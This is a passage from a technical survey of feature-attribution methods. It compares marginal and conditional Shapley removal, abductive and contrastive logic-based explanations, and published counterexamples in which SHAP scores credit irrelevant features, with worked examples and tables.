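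Ideally, scores would depend only on real cases and give nothing to unused features, but the two models show that scores can't do both if they must add up. Scores that depend only on real cases would be the same for both models. The first model doesn't use $x_1$ or $x_2$, and the second doesn't use $x_3$, so all three scores would have to be zero, but they must add up to 2. Kumar and colleagues call the choice of removal rule a "catch-22", and this example fits that description.

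The reliance on impossible inputs also makes marginal scores easy to manipulate. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the artificial ones KernelSHAP generates, so the resulting scores make the models look fair. Exact conditional removal would prevent this manipulation because it never uses the artificial inputs, but a company can rarely compute it.

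### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither rule is right in general. It recommends marginal removal for understanding a particular model and conditional removal for learning about the data through a model. Lundberg and Lee co-wrote both this paper and *Explaining by Removing*.

For a linear model the difference is easy to calculate. Chen and colleagues use $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), where every feature averages zero and has a variance of 1. Marginal removal gives scores of 1, 2 and 3, whatever the correlations. Suppose $x_2$ and $x_3$ are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$ and $x_1$ is independent of both. Conditional removal then gives

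$$\phi_1 = 1 \qquad \phi_2 = 2 + \frac{\rho}{2} \qquad \phi_3 = 3 - \frac{\rho}{2}$$

As the correlation approaches 1, the two features become indistinguishable in the data, and the last two scores both approach 2.5. In the limit, conditional removal gives the features equal credit even though their weights differ.

To test marginal removal, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal score and by conditional score, replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The log odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. However, the model is linear in the log odds, so a feature's marginal score is exactly the change from setting it to its average. The experiment confirms what marginal scores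 measure, but the conditional ranking could hardly have done better. Applicants also may not be able to change a feature to its average.

Chen and colleagues tested conditional removal on measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response by adding up 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, trained a Lasso model to predict it, and ranked the genes by the average size of their scores. Conditional removal put more of the 40 genes near the top than marginal removal did. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, and marginal removal gives the dropped genes a score of zero, even if one of them was the real source of the response. Conditional removal shares the credit among correlated genes, which is useful to a biologist deciding which genes to test next.

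But Chen and colleagues also found an easier way to share credit among correlated features. They trained an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight over such features, and explained it with marginal removal. This found the genes about as well as the conditional scores did. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. So a question about the data may call for a different model rather than a different removal rule.

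Chen and colleagues give another use for conditional removal. They trained a model on health survey data to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). When they included BMI in the explanation, it got a substantial score because it correlates with features the model does use. If the feature were race, such a score could help an auditor detect a model that discriminates through proxies. Sundararajan and Najmi consider this kind of score misleading. Both positions make sense, because the score is evidence that the feature carries information about the output, but not that the model uses it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor could also find proxies with an ordinary correlation analysis.

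### An exact copy of a feature

Once unused features can earn credit, somebody has to decide which features to include in the explanation. Kumar and colleagues show why this matters by adding a copy of an existing feature. Suppose a model has features A and B, the payoff is 0 when nothing is known, and

$$v(A) = 2 \qquad v(B) = 4 \qquad v(AB) = 5$$

A adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes after B, so its score is the average, 1.5. B adds 4 if it comes first and 3 if it comes after A, so it scores 3.5.

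Now add a feature C that always equals B, and use conditional removal. Knowing C is as good as knowing B, and knowing both is no better than knowing either. With three features, A comes first in a third of the orders instead of half. It adds 2 in those orders and 1 in all the others:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1 \approx 1.33$$

B adds 4 if it comes first, 3 if it comes after A alone, and nothing once C is known:

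$$\phi_B = \phi_C = \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 4 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 3 \approx 1.83$$

The model's predictions haven't changed for any real case, and the scores still add up to 5. But B's score has fallen by almost half, and B and C together now score 3.67, more than B scored alone. Adding more copies also changes the ranking. If B appears three times in all, A and each copy score 1.25. If it appears four times, A scores 1.2 and each copy only 0.95, so a reader would conclude that A is the most important feature.

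Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree for this reason, if B is a sensitive feature and only one audit includes its proxy. Under the causes-first averaging of Frye, Feige and Rowat, C scores zero if B causes it. Kumar and colleagues say that A and B also return to their earlier scores of 1.5 and 3.5, but this depends on how the orders are weighted. Three orders put B before C, and one of them starts with A. If the three count equally, A still scores 1.33 and B scores 3.67. The earlier scores return only if the order that starts with A gets half the weight.

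The same ambiguity explains why *The many Shapley values for model explanation* claims that conditional removal breaks additivity. In its example, $y$ scores 22.5 in the model $y^2$ and nothing in the model $x$, but 13.25 in their sum. These numbers come from treating $y$ as the only feature of the first model and $x$ as the only feature of the second. If both models are treated as having both features, $y$ scores 11.25 in the first and 2 in the second, which add up to 13.25. Conditional removal therefore preserves additivity, but only when the list of features is the same for every model.

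Marginal removal gives no credit to a copy that the model ignores. If the model does use the copy, the scores depend on how training happened to split the weight between the copy and the original. A linear model could put all its weight on B, or half on B and half on its copy C, and make the same predictions for every real case, but B's marginal score would be half as large in the second model.

### Explanations as statistics

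The advice to choose a removal rule by the question it answers fits Bordt and colleagues' comparison of explanations to summary statistics such as the mean and the median. Both statistics are useful for describing incomes, and both have known limitations, but nobody would run a benchmark to find out which describes distributions better. Similarly, the marginal and conditional scores of a proxy for race can both be correct, and no experiment will show that one is the true importance.

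They also describe a respectable way to argue that a statistic captures an ordinary concept, which is to list the properties that any version of the concept must have and then prove that only one formula has them. Defenders of Shapley values have used the uniqueness theorem in this way. But the theorem doesn't determine the payoff function, and the two removal rules give different answers in exactly the cases where people want to know what "important" means.

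Choosing the removal rule to fit the question settles part of the dispute. It explains why crediting an unused feature is a mistake when reporting which features the model uses, but useful when searching for proxies. A biologist still has to work out how to estimate a conditional distribution, and an auditor still has to decide how many near-copies of a feature to include. Some users will also keep misreading the scores even if their software applies the right rule. Bordt and colleagues give the example of the p-value, which has a valid meaning that scientists regularly get wrong.

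Their view also makes SHAP harder to defend. If a statistic already measures the property someone cares about, they say, that person should use it instead of inferring the property from a general-purpose explanation. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is fair should compute a measure of fairness rather than infer it from a zero score like the one the rejected woman's gender received in the admissions example. Chen and colleagues' own examples support this, because the Elastic Net and the correlation analysis were simpler than conditional Shapley scores. Shapley attribution still has an advantage for anyone who needs shares that add up.

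Researchers have not agreed on one rule for removing features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that the question of which attribution is correct is usually a question of which axioms one prefers, and it proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind the scores. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes the choice between conditional and marginal scores as controversial and computes both. For a linear model, this is a sensible precaution. If a feature has nonzero conditional scores but a marginal score of zero for everyone, the model gives it no weight, and the auditor can look for the features that stand in for it.

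## Which feature values guarantee a prediction

Marginal and conditional removal fill in the missing features differently, but both then take an average. Someone asking what settled a decision may care less about averages than about which feature values guaranteed it, as the high income guaranteed the loan. Since about 2018, researchers in the field of formal explainability have used methods from logic to prove which values guarantee a prediction.

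### "Why?" and "why not something else?"

Let $x$ be the input we want to explain, $N$ the set of all features, and $\mathbb{F}$ the set of all possible inputs, meaning every combination of values the features can take. A set of features $A$ is sufficient for the prediction if every input that agrees with $x$ on $A$ gets the same prediction:

$$\forall z\in\mathbb{F}:\quad z_A = x_A \;\Rightarrow\; f(z)=f(x)$$

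An abductive explanation, or AXp, is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if we take out any of its features. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, treats it as an answer to the question "Why?". The matching answer to "Why not something else?" is a contrastive explanation, or CXp. This is a set of features $C$ whose values can change the prediction while all the others stay as they are:

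$$\exists z\in\mathbb{F}:\quad z_{N\setminus C} = x_{N\setminus C} \;\text{ and }\; f(z)\neq f(x)$$

Again, the set must contain no unnecessary features. "Something else" means any other prediction, though *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) notes that asking about a particular one is simple.

For the loan applicant with a high income and no guarantor, the income is the only AXp because it guarantees approval, and the only CXp because changing it is enough to get a refusal.

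### Finding an explanation by deletion

The set of all features is always sufficient, because the only input that agrees with $x$ on every feature is $x$ itself. We can find an AXp by starting from this set and trying to drop the features one at a time. A feature stays out if the remaining features still guarantee the prediction, and otherwise it goes back in. Here is the procedure at the input (1, 1) for two models, one that outputs 1 only if both features are 1 and another that outputs 1 if either is.

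| Step | $x_1$ AND $x_2$ | $x_1$ OR $x_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try to drop feature 1 | (0, 1) gives 0, so keep it | (0, 1) gives 1, so drop it |
| Try to drop feature 2 | (1, 0) gives 0, so keep it | (0, 0) gives 0, so keep it |
| AXp | {1, 2} | {2} |

If we had tried dropping feature 2 first, we would have found {1} for the OR model, so the order can affect which AXp we find. One pass is enough in any order. Adding features to a sufficient set always leaves it sufficient, so if we can't drop a feature at one step, we can't drop it after removing others either. With $n$ features, this takes $n$ checks rather than one for each of the $2^n$ subsets.

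To find a CXp, we instead start with all the features free to vary and fix them one at a time at their actual values, releasing a feature again only if fixing it makes a different prediction impossible. In the AND model, the output can still be 0 after we fix feature 1, as in (1, 0), but not if we also fix feature 2, so feature 2 stays free and the CXp is {2}. In the OR model, fixing either feature at 1 guarantees an output of 1, so both stay free and the CXp is {1, 2}.

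Each check is a search for a counterexample, an input that keeps the fixed values but gets a different prediction. For anything larger than a toy model, someone translates the model into logical formulas or linear inequalities, and a program called a solver does the search. The result can be much shorter than the model's own rule. Marques-Silva uses the example of a decision tree trained on tic-tac-toe positions. One path to a prediction tests five squares, but an X in each of the two right-hand corners guarantees that prediction, whatever is in the other three.

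### How the two kinds of explanation fit together

The AND model has one AXp, {1, 2}, and two CXps, {1} and {2}, because its prediction needs both values and changing either one can overturn it. The OR model has two AXps, {1} and {2}, and one CXp, {1, 2}, because either value is enough and both have to change to overturn the prediction. Shapley scores show this distinction less plainly. When all four inputs are equally likely, each feature scores 3/8 in the AND model and 1/8 in the OR model. The two features score equally in both models, so equal scores don't show whether the prediction needed both values or just one.

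In these models, and in general, every AXp shares a feature with every CXp. If an AXp shared no feature with some CXp, we could keep every value in the AXp and still change the prediction by changing the features in the CXp. This is impossible because the values in an AXp guarantee the prediction. Conversely, if a set of features is not sufficient, some input matches $x$ on those features but gets a different prediction. The features on which that input differs from $x$ contain a CXp, which therefore shares no feature with the set. So a set is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every CXp. An AXp is such a set from which no feature can be removed, called a minimal hitting set of the CXps. Likewise, the CXps are the minimal hitting sets of the AXps. Létoffé and colleagues trace this duality to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults.

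Duality is useful because one kind of explanation is often easier to find than the other. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to quickly list all the CXps of a decision tree with yes-or-no features. For each path to a different outcome, the method lists the features that would have to change for the input to follow it. It then discards any list that contains a shorter one. Listing all the AXps is harder. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that computing the contrastive examples and then solving the hitting-set problem is often a more efficient way to find an AXp with as few features as possible than searching for it directly. The hitting-set problem is hard in theory, but modern solvers can handle it in practice.

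A feature is relevant to a prediction if it occurs in at least one AXp, necessary if it occurs in all of them, and irrelevant if it occurs in none. Suppose a lender approves residents who have a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant is a resident with both. The AXps are {residency, income} and {residency, guarantor}, and the CXps are {residency} and {income, guarantor}. Residency is necessary, while income and guarantor are relevant but not necessary. By duality, a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can alter the prediction. Duality also implies, as *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) points out, that a feature is in some AXp exactly when it is in some CXp.

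A feature can be irrelevant to one prediction but relevant to others from the same model. In the original loan example, the missing guarantor is irrelevant to the approval, despite its Shapley score of −1/8, but the model uses the guarantor to decide about applicants without a high income.

### Adversarial examples that change few features

An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that gets a different prediction. The alteration is often a tiny change to many pixels of an image, but we can also measure it by the number of features changed. A CXp is then the set of features changed in an adversarial example where every change is necessary. Another adversarial example may change fewer features. For the resident, {residency} and {income, guarantor} are both CXps, although the second contains one more feature. The size of each change doesn't count, so a CXp might depend on raising someone's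 income a hundredfold, and it doesn't give the new values.

Adversarial examples also show that the notion of a guarantee is coarse. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) gives a model with three features in which any two of the input's values guarantee the prediction. Seven adversarial examples change two features, and none changes only one. Fixing feature 3 excludes six of the seven, fixing feature 1 excludes five, and fixing feature 2 excludes three. No single feature guarantees the prediction, so the definition of an AXp treats all three alike, even though feature 3 comes close to guaranteeing it.

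### Guarantees over impossible inputs

A guarantee over all possible inputs also covers inputs that never occur, and critics object to marginal removal for the same reason. Suppose a model approves anyone who is at least 18 and has worked for at least five years. For a 40-year-old with ten years of work, the AXp contains both age and work history, because the model would reject a 12-year-old with ten years of work.

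One reply, covered in Marques-Silva's survey, is to add constraints and guarantee the prediction only for inputs that satisfy them. If we rule out people under 18 who have worked for five years, the work history is enough to guarantee the prediction and age becomes irrelevant. The explanation is shorter, but somebody has to write the constraints correctly, and the guarantee no longer covers an application with a mistyped age.

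Constraints also bring back credit for unused features. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, the model outputs its first input, and the second input always equals the first. If we allow all combinations of values, the only AXp at (1, 1) is {1}. If we allow only inputs in which the two are equal, fixing the second at 1 also guarantees the output, so {2} is an AXp too and the second feature is relevant even though the model never uses it. We therefore still have to choose between describing the model and describing its behaviour on real cases when we replace averages with guarantees.

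### Long explanations and long lists

A guarantee can require many features, especially when the output is a number. Létoffé and colleagues treat two numerical outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, every feature with a nonzero weight in a linear model is necessary, because changing any of them changes the output at least slightly. The AXp for a predicted rent would then be the entire description of the flat. Shapley scores are more useful here, since they at least attribute a dollar amount to each feature. A larger tolerance shortens the AXp, but the explanation then depends on which tolerance is chosen.

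*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) shortens explanations in another way, by accepting a high probability in place of certainty. In the three-feature model of Huang and colleagues, fixing feature 3 gives the same prediction for five of the six combinations of the other two features. If those combinations are equally likely and we require only 80%, feature 3 is enough by itself. But this approach requires an assumption about how likely the inputs are. It can also invalidate the reasoning behind the deletion procedure, because adding a feature to a set can lower the probability of the prediction. In the loan example, the chance of approval is 3/4 when we fix nothing and 1/2 when we fix the absence of a guarantor. These probabilities are also the payoffs we used to calculate the Shapley scores.

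A prediction can also have a great many AXps. If a model approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 criteria, an applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756 AXps, one for each choice of 10. This would matter in a dispute. If a high income and being married each guaranteed approval, a bank could give a valid explanation that reported the income and left out marital status. Marques-Silva doesn't regard different AXps as conflicting, and he says it is often practical to explore them. A list of all the relevant features would expose the bank's omission, but it wouldn't distinguish a feature that occurs in every AXp from one that occurs in a single AXp among thousands. This is one reason to build scores from AXps.

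### What solvers can handle

The time needed to find one AXp depends on the type of model. According to Marques-Silva, fast algorithms exist for decision trees, naive Bayes classifiers and monotonic models, whose output never falls when a feature rises. For random forests the problem is hard in theory, but solvers find one efficiently in practice. In 2022 he did not claim the same for large neural networks.

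Methods for neural networks have improved since then, but they usually prove a weaker guarantee. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), for example, the guarantee covers only inputs within a fixed distance of the original. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) uses the same kind of limit. Its explanations of handwritten digits allow each free pixel to change by at most a set amount, so a larger change might still alter the prediction.

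On a network with only 20 nonlinear units, their method took 21 seconds per digit on average. On one with about 230,000 such units and 17 million parameters, a standard explanation took about four hours per digit and contained 452 of the 784 pixels. The explanation was this long partly because each solver check was limited to 60 seconds. When a check runs out of time, the procedure keeps the pixel, so the guarantee holds but the set may include unnecessary pixels.

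De Palma and colleagues therefore propose a looser definition that separates the pixels the solver could not decide from those for which it found an alteration that changes the prediction. On the same network, the solver found such an alteration for an average of 207 pixels and left 249 undecided, and the time fell to about 74 minutes. These averages come from three images, and the network had been trained to make such proofs easier. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that networks of this size are small compared with those used in many real applications.

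For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues suggest checking explanations against a sample of inputs and outputs, such as the training data. A set of feature values counts as sufficient if everyone in the sample who shares them gets the same prediction. This is quick to check, and all the inputs can be real ones. But if nobody else in the sample has a patient's exact blood pressure, her blood pressure alone counts as sufficient, and so does any other value that only she has. Sundararajan and Najmi's objection about sparse data applies here as much as to conditional removal. A new patient could have the same blood pressure and get the opposite prediction. The explanation would then fit both outcomes, which is the flaw Marques-Silva objects to in informal methods.

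## Weight on irrelevant features and none on decisive ones

Abductive explanations (AXps) provide a check on Shapley scores. Many readers would expect a feature that occurs in no AXp to have a score of zero, and a feature that guarantees the prediction by itself to have a nonzero score. Since 2023, Huang, Marques-Silva and Létoffé have published small models in which both expectations fail, sometimes for the same prediction. They calculate the scores exactly, which rules out sampling error. They also treat all combinations of feature values as equally likely, which makes the features independent, so the choice between marginal and conditional removal can't explain the results either.

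### Two features

The smallest example comes from a family of models in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024). The model has two features, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 when $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs −1/2 if $x_2 = 0$ and 3/2 if $x_2 = 1$.

At the input (1, 1) the output is 1. Fixing $x_1$ at 1 guarantees this output whatever $x_2$ is, but fixing $x_2$ at 1 does not, because the output at (0, 1) is 3/2. The only AXp is therefore {1}, and the second feature is irrelevant.

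The payoffs are averages over the inputs that match what is known:

- With nothing known, $v(\varnothing) = (-\tfrac12 + \tfrac32 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4$.
- With $x_1 = 1$ known, $v(1) = (1 + 1)/2 = 1$.
- With $x_2 = 1$ known, $v(2) = (\tfrac32 + 1)/2 = 5/4$.
- With both known, $v(1,2) = 1$.

| Order | $x_1$ adds | $x_2$ adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ first | 1 − 3/4 = 1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| $x_2$ first | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 5/4 − 3/4 = 1/2 |
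| Average | 0 | 1/4 |

The decisive feature, $x_1$, scores 0, and the irrelevant one gets the whole gap between the prediction and the baseline. Learning $x_1$ fixes the output at 1 in either order, but this raises the expected output in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so the two changes cancel.

It's worth asking how delicate this example is. Write $a$ for the output that $x_1 = 1$ guarantees, $b$ for the output at (0, 1) and $c$ for the output at (0, 0). Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, work out the scores at (1, 1) for any such model:

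$$\phi_1 = \frac{a}{2} - \frac{3b}{8} - \frac{c}{8} \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{b-c}{8}$$

The loan example fits this pattern. If $x_1$ is the high income and $x_2$ is the absence of a guarantor, then $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 1$, and the formulas give 3/8 and −1/8, as before.

The decisive feature scores exactly zero only if $a = (3b + c)/4$. Infinitely many models satisfy this, but a small change to any one of the three outputs makes the score nonzero. The rest of the mismatch is much more robust. The irrelevant feature scores zero only if $b = c$, and it outscores the decisive one whenever $a$ lies between $b$ and the midpoint of $b$ and $c$. If $b = 3/2$ and $c = -1/2$, this happens for every $a$ between 1/2 and 3/2.

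### The honours student

Létoffé and colleagues reuse a three-feature example in their 2026 overview. It is easier to picture as a college's forecast of how many extracurricular activities a student will take up, based on whether she is an honours student, whether her home is urban, and whether she studies humanities, arts or sciences.

| Student | Humanities | Arts | Sciences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
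| Honours, any home | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not honours, urban home | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Not honours, other home | 0 | 4 | 0 |

For an honours student from an urban home who studies sciences, the model predicts one activity, and her honours status guarantees that prediction whatever her home or subject. The average prediction over all twelve possible students is 17/12. Learning only that her home is urban raises the average to 5/3, because of the seven activities in the arts column. Learning only that she studies sciences lowers it to 1/2, where it stays if we also learn that her home is urban.

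With the usual weights for three features, the score of her honours status is

$$\tfrac13\left(1-\tfrac{17}{12}\right)+\tfrac16\left(1-\tfrac53\right)+\tfrac16\left(1-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac13\left(1-\tfrac12\right) = \tfrac{-5-4+3+6}{36} = 0$$

Her home changes the forecast only if it comes first, and her field changes it only if it comes before her honours status:

$$\phi_{\text{home}} = \tfrac13\left(\tfrac53-\tfrac{17}{12}\right) = \tfrac1{12} \approx 0.083$$

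$$\phi_{\text{field}} = \tfrac13\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac{17}{12}\right)+\tfrac16\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac53\right) = -\tfrac12$$

(One row of the published calculation misprints the payoff 5/3 as 10/12, but the scores are right.) While she remains an honours student, changing her field or home would not alter the prediction. Yet someone who read these scores as importance would conclude that her field of study mattered most and her honours status not at all.

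Her scores also depend on the model's predictions for students quite unlike her. Suppose the model predicted 3 and 2 activities, instead of 7 and 4, for arts students who are not in the honours programme. The predictions for honours students stay the same, and so does the reason for hers. Yet her honours status now scores 0.28, her home 0.03 and her field −0.22, which puts honours first instead of last.

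### Mismatches in yes-or-no models

In both examples, the model has possible outputs above and below the prediction. A yes-or-no model doesn't, because its only outputs are 0 and 1. If one feature guarantees a "yes" by itself, learning its value always takes the forecast to 1, the maximum, so the feature can never lower the forecast and its score is always positive. The complete reversal in the two-feature example therefore can't happen in a yes-or-no model, but milder mismatches can. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) sorts them into types.

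One of their functions shows two types of mismatch between Shapley scores and relevance. Its output copies $x_2$ if $x_1$ is 1, and copies $x_3$ if $x_1$ is 0. At (1, 0, 1) the output is 0. The values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ guarantee this and form the only AXp, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. It still scores 1/8, because when $x_1$ is unknown, learning that $x_3 = 1$ raises the expected output.

At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1, and fixing either the switch and $x_2$ or $x_2$ and $x_3$ guarantees it. This time the switch is relevant, but its Shapley value is 0. Learning the switch raises the forecast from 3/4 to 1 if we know only $x_2$, and lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2 if we know only $x_3$. It changes nothing if we know neither or both of the other features, so the rise and the fall cancel in the average.

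Huang and Marques-Silva then went through all 65,536 functions that take four yes-or-no features and return a yes or a no, including the two that always give the same answer. Each function has 16 possible inputs, which makes 1,048,576 predictions.

| Type | What happens | Functions with at least one case | Cases found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I1 | An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.67% | 781,696 |
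| I2 | An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one in absolute value | 61.72% | 105,184 |
| I3 | A relevant feature scores zero | 11.90% | 43,008 |
| I4 | I1 and I3 occur in the same prediction | 3.96% | 5,728 |

The 99.67% is a share of functions, not predictions. A function counts if the mismatch occurs at any of its 16 inputs, so the figure is bound to be high. The last column counts features, so a prediction with several irrelevant features that have non-zero scores adds several cases to the 781,696.

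We can estimate the share of predictions with the first type of mismatch by counting from the definitions. Leaving out the two constant functions, 585,472 predictions have at least one irrelevant feature, with 816,384 irrelevant features in total. About 96% of those features have a non-zero score, so between 52% and 56% of all predictions show the mismatch. This is far less than 99.67%, but irrelevant features still rarely have a score of zero.

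The more serious mismatches are rarer. An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one in about 10% of the predictions, and a relevant feature scores zero in at most 4%. In somewhat more than 1,500 predictions, every irrelevant feature outscores every relevant one.

One of these extreme cases has the input (0, 0, 0, 1). The model outputs 0 if $x_1$ is 0 and exactly one of the other three features differs from its value in this input. Otherwise it outputs 1. The last three features together guarantee the output of 1 and form the only AXp. The first feature is irrelevant but scores −0.172, while the three relevant ones score 0.120 each. Its score is negative because its value of 0 makes an output of 1 less likely when any of the others is unknown.

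Létoffé and colleagues add two types of case. In one, an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score, as here. In the other, an irrelevant feature and a relevant one have scores of the same sign, so a reader can't pick out the irrelevant features by the signs of their scores.

The mismatches also occur in models with more than four features. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, give constructions that work for any number of features above two or three, depending on the type of mismatch. For example, the switch could choose between two copies of the same function, each with its own features, instead of between two single features. If both copies are given the same values, every set of known features has a mirror image, with the two copies exchanged, in which learning the switch moves the forecast by the same amount in the opposite direction.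 The two sets are the same size and so have the same weight, so their effects cancel and the switch always scores zero. This proves that large models with the mismatch exist, but not that they are common.

### Trained models

Most of the 65,536 functions have no pattern worth learning, so frequencies among them are weak evidence about models trained on data. Huang and Marques-Silva therefore also trained a decision tree on each of six public benchmark data sets with six to ten yes-or-no features. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one on 3.1% to 59.4% of all possible inputs, depending on the tree. In one prediction with nine features, the two irrelevant ones ranked second and third, above six relevant ones. No relevant feature scored exactly zero in any of the six models.

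A separate problem is that, for the same six models, the SHAP package ranked the features in the same order as the exact scores in only 3.53% of 3,200 predictions.

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva look at two decision trees published by other researchers. One uses nine features, including the patient's age group, symptoms and area of residence, to identify a form of meningitis. The other, from a textbook, predicts whether a fruit is ripe from features such as its colour and the sound it makes. They also built five decision diagrams from public data sets. A decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches can rejoin.

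| Model | Inputs checked | Share in which an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meningitis tree | 768 | 19.7% (151) |
| Ripeness tree | 486 | 16.9% (82) |
| Five decision diagrams | 200 each for four, 66 for the fifth | 11.5% to 33.3% |

One input to the meningitis tree describes a patient over the age of five who lives in a rural area and is not vomiting. His age guarantees the prediction when combined with either his area or the absence of vomiting. He also has no petechiae, the small red spots that bleeding under the skin can cause, which is irrelevant to the prediction. But the absence of petechiae scores −0.143, about three times as much in absolute value as his area or the absence of vomiting, which score 0.045 each. A doctor who used the scores to decide what to recheck would check for petechiae before confirming where he lives, although a mistake about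 petechiae could not have changed the prediction.

Other reversals are too small to mislead anybody. In two more predictions from the same tree, living in an urban area is part of one AXp and scores 0, while some irrelevant features score 0.0003 or 0.0004. A reversal this small counts as much toward the 151 as the one about petechiae, so 19.7% is not the share of predictions in which a doctor would be misled.

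### What the uniform distribution does to the counts

The meningitis tree has eight features with two values and one with three, and its 768 inputs are all the possible combinations of those values, not 768 patients. Each combination gets the same weight in the count and in the averages used to calculate the scores. This amounts to an imaginary population in which half the patients are in a coma, and coma is equally common among patients with and without seizures. The 486 fruits are likewise all the possible combinations of the six features' values. For the decision diagrams, Huang and Marques-Silva drew the inputs from data but still calculated the scores with uniform averages.

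Shapley scores depend on how common the inputs are, but relevance doesn't, as long as every input is possible. In the two-feature example, suppose that $x_2$ is 1 in nine cases out of ten instead of half, and that the features remain independent. The average output rises to 1.15, the decisive feature's score changes from 0 to −0.2, and the irrelevant feature's score falls from 1/4 to 0.05. The irrelevant feature still has a non-zero score, but the decisive one now has four times as much weight. With a realistic population, the share of reversals in the meningitis tree could be lower or higher than 19.7%, and we can't tell which from the published counts.

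Replacing the average with a single reference input avoided the mismatch in the loan example, where the comparison with an applicant who had neither qualification gave the irrelevant guarantor a score of zero. But Huang and Marques-Silva report far more mismatches with such baselines than with averages in initial experiments on yes-or-no models, though they give no figures.

### Models with continuous outputs

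The first counterexamples were classifiers, and a natural objection is that their scores depended on treating class labels as numbers. If the classes "cat", "dog" and "horse" are numbered 0, 1 and 2, we can compute an average, but it isn't meaningful. The objection is weaker when the label is a count of activities, and it doesn't apply to regression models, whose outputs are real quantities. Létoffé and colleagues therefore looked for the same mismatch in regression models.

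Their first regression model has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1/2 and 3/2. If $x_1$ is at least 1/2, the output is $x_1$. If $x_1$ is below 1/2, the output is $x_2 - 2$ when $x_2$ is also below 1/2 and $x_2 + 1$ when it is not. At (1, 1), $x_1$ alone determines the output, but its Shapley value is 0 and that of $x_2$ is 1/2. The output can now take infinitely many values, but it still jumps when $x_1$ crosses 1/2, and many practical models have no such jumps.

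The next model is Lipschitz continuous, which means that the output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves. Researchers value this property because it limits how much a small alteration of the input can do, and some train neural networks to have it. Both features now range from 0 to 2. With one constant in the published family set to 1/4, the model simplifies to

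$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 & x_1\le 1,\ x_2\le 1\\ x_1 + (x_1-1) & x_1\ge 1,\ x_2\le 1\\ x_1 + 7(x_1-1)(x_2-1) & x_1\le 1,\ x_2\ge 1\\ x_1 + (x_1-1)(2-x_2) & x_1\ge 1,\ x_2\ge 1\end{cases}$$

The function is continuous, and its output changes by at most about 10.6 times the distance moved. Every piece equals 1 when $x_1 = 1$, so the first feature again guarantees the output at (1, 1). The average output is 3/4, and it rises to 5/4 when only $x_2 = 1$ is known. These payoffs match those of the two-feature example, so the scores are again 0 for the first feature and 1/4 for the second.

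This model still has creases where the pieces meet. Létoffé and colleagues sketch how to smooth them out with polynomials that preserve the averages, as many times differentiable as one likes. A single polynomial is enough, as it turns out. Write $u = x_1 - 1$ and $w = x_2 - 1$, both between −1 and 1, and take

$$f = 1 + u + \tfrac34u^2(1-6w^2)$$

At $u = 0$ the output is 1, whatever $w$ is. Over the whole range, $u$ averages 0 and both $u^2$ and $w^2$ average 1/3, so the average output is $1 + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13\cdot(1-2) = 3/4$. If only $w = 0$ is known, the average is $1 + \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13 = 5/4$. These payoffs are the same as before, so the scores are too.

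Smoothness therefore doesn't prevent the mismatch, but the absence of interactions can prevent irrelevant features from getting nonzero scores. In a GAM with independent features, if even small changes in the output count, an irrelevant feature must have a flat curve, so its score is zero. A relevant feature can still score zero, as it does in a linear model when its value equals its average.

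## Whether the counterexamples show an error or a different question

Both sides accept the arithmetic in these examples, but the critics say that scores like the missing guarantor's −1/8 are wrong. Defenders can reply that the scores correctly answer a question the critics aren't asking. Knowing which part of the calculation makes the scores differ from what the critics expect helps in judging between them.

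The critics blame the payoff because it uses the numerical size of the model's outputs, including outputs for people quite unlike the one whose prediction we want to explain. They also blame the Shapley formula because it counts every set of known features, including sets that leave out the decisive one. We can test both claims by changing the payoff and the formula one at a time and recalculating.

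### Asking only whether the prediction stays the same

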